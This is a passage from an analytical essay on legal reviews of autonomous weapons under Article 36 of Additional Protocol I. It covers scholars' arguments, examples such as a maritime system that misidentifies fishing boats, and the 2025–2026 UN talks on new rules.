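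As a party to the Protocol, Australia would have to start its review earlier. Article 36 applies when a state acquires a weapon, so Australian reviewers should reach a conclusion before the government commits to the purchase. On Buchan's reading, they would also have to consider rules on privacy and any other international law that binds Australia.

The timing of the review changes if India buys commercial drones and its soldiers later rig them to drop grenades, as Ukrainian forces have done. According to the Lieber Institute's post, a commercial drone arguably needs no review at purchase, because its makers did not design it as a weapon. Once soldiers modify it, the drone may become part of a weapon system, or dropping grenades from it may be a new method of warfare. A duty to review before fielding would then arise close to the front, far from the ministry that bought the drones. The post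 suggests letting a military legal adviser there decide whether the change is large enough to need a full national review.

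## Legal review of autonomous weapons and the debate over a ban

In her January 2024 post for the Lieber Institute, Jevglevskaja explains why the reviewer of an ordinary weapon can leave targeting law largely to its operator. Nobody could foresee every way of misusing the weapon, so the reviewer may presume that the operator will obey the rules.

She argues that this presumption fails for an autonomous weapon system. The person who launches one may not know when it will strike or where the target will be, and so cannot judge whether the attack is lawful. Commanders normally make this judgement shortly before an attack, with a legal adviser's help. Jevglevskaja would move the analysis to the weapons review and require the reviewer to restrict the system's use if the reviewer doubts that it can comply with targeting law. She had already argued in *Challenges to Article 36 Reviews Posed by Autonomous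 Weapons Systems (AWS)* (2021), the eighth chapter of her book, that machine learning requires a new understanding of how targeting law applies to such systems.

Damian Copeland, an Australian colonel, reached a similar conclusion in his Australian National University thesis, *The Article 36 legal review of weapons enhanced by AI (autonomous weapons)*. He finds the traditional process insufficient because it does not consider targeting law in detail, and he proposes adding a "functional review" to check the system's functions against that law.

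More of the analysis has to move when people decide less. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by AWS*, argues that selecting a target means narrowing down candidates in several stages, and that even a genuinely autonomous system does not automate all of them. A commander who sends a drone against tanks in one valley for the next ten minutes has already done much of the selecting, far more than one who sends it to search a coastline for a week. Jevglevskaja's argument applies most strongly in the second case.

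Buchan leaves more of the work to the commander, who usually knows the battlefield better than a reviewer can. He describes review as a "dyadic process", in which reviewers tell commanders how to use a complicated weapon lawfully. His example is a driverless vehicle with a machine gun. In tests it distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much worse at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer would give commanders a checklist so that they deploy the vehicle only in suitable conditions.

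A checklist works as long as the conditions at launch still hold when the vehicle fires. If the vehicle operates alone for days, the weather may change after the commander completes the checklist. The reviewer would then need to require a technical safeguard, such as software that stops the gun from firing in heavy rain.

### The fishing boats

Jevglevskaja gives the example of a maritime system that recognises hostile vessels by certain defined characteristics and attacks them. During testing, it mistakes friendly fishing boats for hostile vessels because they share some of those characteristics. The system might still pass a review limited to weapons law, since its missiles could be accurate and cause no forbidden kind of injury. The fault lies in how it applies the targeting rule of distinction.

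She suggests that the reviewer might require additional equipment to tell friend from foe. This would help only partly, because such equipment usually sends a signal and clears only boats that return a coded reply. The law also protects civilian fishing boats of neutral and enemy countries, which would not carry a device to send that reply.

She also suggests requiring a person to intervene before any attack. That could protect all the boats if the operator has a working link to the system, enough time and a clear enough picture to recognise a fishing boat. It also restores much of the old presumption, because a person again decides on each attack. But the navy could no longer use the system where communications fail, which may be where it wanted an autonomous weapon.

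A reviewer could also limit where the navy uses the system. Suppose the system mistakes one fishing boat in a hundred for a hostile vessel. In a strait with 500 fishing boats and five enemy warships, it would identify about five fishing boats as hostile, along with the warships. In a stretch of ocean that fishing boats never enter, it would endanger none of them. The reviewer therefore cannot judge whether the system is lawful from its error rate alone, and has to know where the navy plans to use it.

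Buchan lists similar conditions for systems whose behaviour experts cannot adequately explain or predict. A reviewer might allow them only for defence, only in stable environments, or only under constant human control. If no such condition is adequate, the state cannot deploy the weapon.

### Which parts to review

Weapon systems use autonomy for many purposes, including navigation and self-repair. Jevglevskaja focuses mainly on the functions that detect, classify, select, track and engage targets, because these relate most directly to death, injury and damage. But she warns against reviewing the targeting software alone. The software depends on accurate sensor data about its surroundings, and an unstable platform can make a weapon inaccurate even when the software has identified the target correctly.

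Some software only recommends targets and leaves the decision to attack to a person. Jevglevskaja thinks it may be "cavalier" not to review this software too, since an operator may be unable to attack discriminately without sound recommendations. This position is firmer than her book's definition of a weapon, which emphasizes damage and injury, would suggest. She acknowledges that others disagree, because some states review only weapons, not other means and methods of warfare.

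Buchan discusses what a legal review could add in the case of Where's Daddy?, software that Israel has used to track people to their homes. The software does not launch attacks, but striking someone at home clearly puts family and neighbours at risk. Buchan would have reviewers warn commanders of that risk and require a careful estimate of civilian harm before each attack. Commanders would also have to consider waiting until fewer civilians were nearby or using a less destructive munition.

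A recent UN text might extend reviews much further. In September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts, where states discuss autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, agreed on a working description of a lethal autonomous weapon system. The description covers a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without an operator's intervention. Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated".

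Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) examines the change in wording. Under the earlier wording, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery was not part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without the data. Under the new wording, a sensor might count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it can feed information into a network that includes one. Sari warns that states might then have to review the sensor under Article 36. The Group's chair maintained that the new wording means essentially the same as the old.

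Jevglevskaja sets a more practical limit by asking which components may affect the operator's ability to use the system lawfully. A camera that supplies images of a target would need review, but a weather station would need it only if bad data could send a missile into the wrong building.

### Systems that learn

Test results are useful only if the system later behaves as it did in the tests. Jevglevskaja points out that this is especially hard to ensure when a system can acquire new behaviours rather than only improve existing ones. Buchan adds that developers often cannot explain why a neural network acts as it does, so a good test record may be "more luck than judgement". An enemy may also interfere with the system, for instance by altering a school bus so that the software classifies it as a military vehicle.

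Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for new international rules, doubts that simulations can solve the problem. In its March 2026 statement to the Group, *Box IV* (2026), it said that realistic simulations can indicate how simpler, deterministic systems will behave, but not more complex ones. This is a good reason not to approve a complex weapon on simulated results alone, though a simulation can still reveal a reason to reject one, as Diller and colleagues' tests of a drone near civilian bystanders did.

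Learning systems also make it harder to decide when a weapon has changed enough to need another review. Jevglevskaja would let a legal adviser near the front assess small changes, such as a software update that adds no behaviour outside the earlier review. In the maritime example, an adviser might approve an update that recognises the same warships faster. An update that added small armed speedboats to the target list should go back to the national reviewers, because it would make the system more likely to mistake fishing boats for targets.

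An adviser in the field may lack the manufacturer's documentation or access to specialists in algorithms and system design, but in an emergency there may be no time to consult the national reviewers. Jevglevskaja does not resolve this conflict. One solution would be for the original review to specify which changes an adviser may approve and require forces to restore the previous software version after any other change.

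Copeland would extend the review across the weapon's whole life. At the "informative" stage, lawyers tell designers what the law requires. At the "determinative" stage, they decide whether the weapon is lawful before anyone uses it in armed conflict. At the "governance" stage, the state monitors whether the weapon remains lawful in service. Australia's 2024 guide, which Buchan quotes, takes much the same approach, extending reviews from a system's "inception" to its "in-service use".

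Buchan rejects continuous review as a legal requirement and would require another review only after a material change. This is the better reading of the word "new", but it does not remove the need for monitoring. Engineers know when they have modified a missile, whereas a state may not learn that software has materially changed itself unless someone is watching for it.

The Group's December draft, *Rolling text* (2025), would reduce the problem. It called on states to ensure that a system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during an operation. It also called for review of modifications with a "significant impact" on targeting functions or expected effects. Stop Killer Robots wanted the word "significant" removed because it feared that states would interpret it too loosely. Removing it might overload reviewers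 with trivial updates, but it would also make it harder to pass off a serious change as a minor one.

### Recent guidance

States have begun to compare their methods. Experts from eight states, including Australia, Singapore and the United States, met in Sydney in April 2024, according to a meeting report reposted by the blog barnoldlaw (2024). At a third meeting, in Geneva in March 2025, government experts presented their national practices.

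UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a March 2026 event introducing a field manual by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The manual sets out realistic scenarios for the use of autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air, with legal questions for each. This suits Jevglevskaja's approach, because a reviewer who must consider targeting law needs situations to apply it to. UNODA also describes a report by SIPRI on procurement, the phase in which states carry out legal reviews and specify how people will interact with a system.

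### The argument about benefits

Reviews apply the law as it stands, but many states and campaigners want new law for autonomous weapons. In *Balancing the lopsided debate on autonomous weapon systems*, a summary of their 2021 chapter, Jevglevskaja and Liivoja point out that both supporters and opponents of a ban make humanitarian arguments. Similar disputes arose over older weapons. Some people defended chemical weapons by arguing that they killed or permanently injured a relatively low proportion of their victims, and the United States said in 2006 that banning cluster munitions would lead to more suffering.

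They complain that the Group's reports described the risks of autonomy in detail but barely mentioned possible benefits, such as self-destructing munitions and greater accuracy in some situations. They think many participants avoided the subject because discussing benefits might make autonomous weapons seem legitimate.

They do not say that they oppose a ban. They ask for a careful assessment of risks as well as benefits, and write that "some form of balancing must take place". But they also suggest that the humanitarian benefits might sometimes be large enough to make using an autonomous weapon "legally or ethically obligatory". This counts against a complete ban, which would in those cases forbid something that the law or morality otherwise required.

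A broad definition would make the conflict worse. In their version for The Strategist, which has the same title, they note that some people count Israel's Iron Dome air defences as autonomous weapons. A ban using that definition could prohibit a system that shoots down rockets headed for towns. The argument is much weaker against a narrower rule, such as a ban on autonomous weapons designed to attack people.

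Some of the benefits also do not depend on a machine choosing its targets. For example, a shell can destroy itself after missing a target that a soldier chose. The December 2025 draft listed self-destruct mechanisms among the possible safeguards for autonomous weapons but did not mention humanitarian benefits, as opponents of new rules do. In September 2026, Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting that autonomous weapons had "big advantages" for compliance with the law and that no new restrictions were necessary, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

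### The case for new rules

Ban advocates can accept almost everything Jevglevskaja says about the difficulty of reviews and still draw a different conclusion. If nobody can reliably test a complex learning system, a reviewer has no sound basis for approving it. Jevglevskaja can answer that the reviewer should then restrict or reject it. That answer works only if the state has a reviewer willing to do so, and few parties to the Protocol are known to review weapons at all. Those that do usually keep the results secret, so outsiders can seldom tell whether a review was rigorous.

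Human Rights Watch also questions human approval as a safeguard. An operator who does not understand how a system reached its decision may be unable to scrutinise its recommended targets and correct errors in time. In the maritime example, an operator who sees only the label "hostile vessel" could mistakenly approve an attack on a fishing boat.

Other objections would remain even if testing were perfect. Stop Killer Robots wants a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly because it believes developers can reduce bias in these systems but not eliminate it. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025), the ICRC recommends new binding rules in response to ethical and humanitarian concerns as well as legal ones. A weapons review cannot settle the ethical concerns because, as Buchan notes, Article 36 requires only a legal assessment. Even if a review showed that a weapon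 identifies soldiers correctly, it would not answer the objection that a machine should not decide to kill them.

Austria objects to leaving the matter to individual states. Its delegate told the same preparatory meeting that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine international law. Conscientious reviewers from two states could examine the maritime system and disagree about how many mistakes are tolerable. Sharing good practice might narrow the disagreement, but only a common rule would oblige both states to apply the same limit.

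States would still need to review weapons under new rules. A state that accepted a ban on autonomous weapons designed to attack people, for example, would have to check its weapons against the ban. This check would be easier because the reviewer could reject an autonomous machine gun because it is designed to attack people, without first establishing how well it tells soldiers from civilians.

### The decisions of 2026

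Jevglevskaja and Liivoja wrote that broad agreement about the way ahead remained "elusive". Support for negotiations has since grown. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) compares that total with the 42 states that backed negotiations on the Group's draft a year earlier. During the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted still more supporters of a binding instrument in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the Group works by consensus, so a few determined opponents can block what a large majority supports.

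Legal reviews have been one of the easier subjects in the UN talks. Jevglevskaja recalls that states barely mentioned them at the first meeting in 2014, and that the Group's reports later gave them increasing prominence. In the December 2025 draft, states "should" conduct reviews "in addition to their legal obligations". Stop Killer Robots asked the Group to delete the words "in addition to their legal obligations" so that the section could become the basis for legal rules.

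By the last day of the September 2026 session, the text used "must" for several duties, including the legal reviews in paragraph 37. Türkiye, which is not a party to the Protocol, accepted this wording on conditions that its delegate read into the record, according to a United Nations transcript. Each state would conduct reviews only as its existing obligations required, and Türkiye did not accept that the "must" paragraphs reflected settled customary law. Its position supports Jevglevskaja's view of custom, and she lists Türkiye among the states that review weapons.

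The Group adopted its report that evening. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and the deletion of important paragraphs. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch also considered the result incomplete, but a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

At the November conference, states agreed only to hold more talks and left open whether any future measures would be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weak outcome to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

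If further talks turn paragraph 37 into a binding duty that does not depend on a state's existing obligations, a country such as India or the United States could take on a treaty duty to review autonomous weapons without joining the Protocol. If the talks produce nothing binding, or if the result includes Türkiye's condition, those countries will remain as free as Jevglevskaja says they are now.
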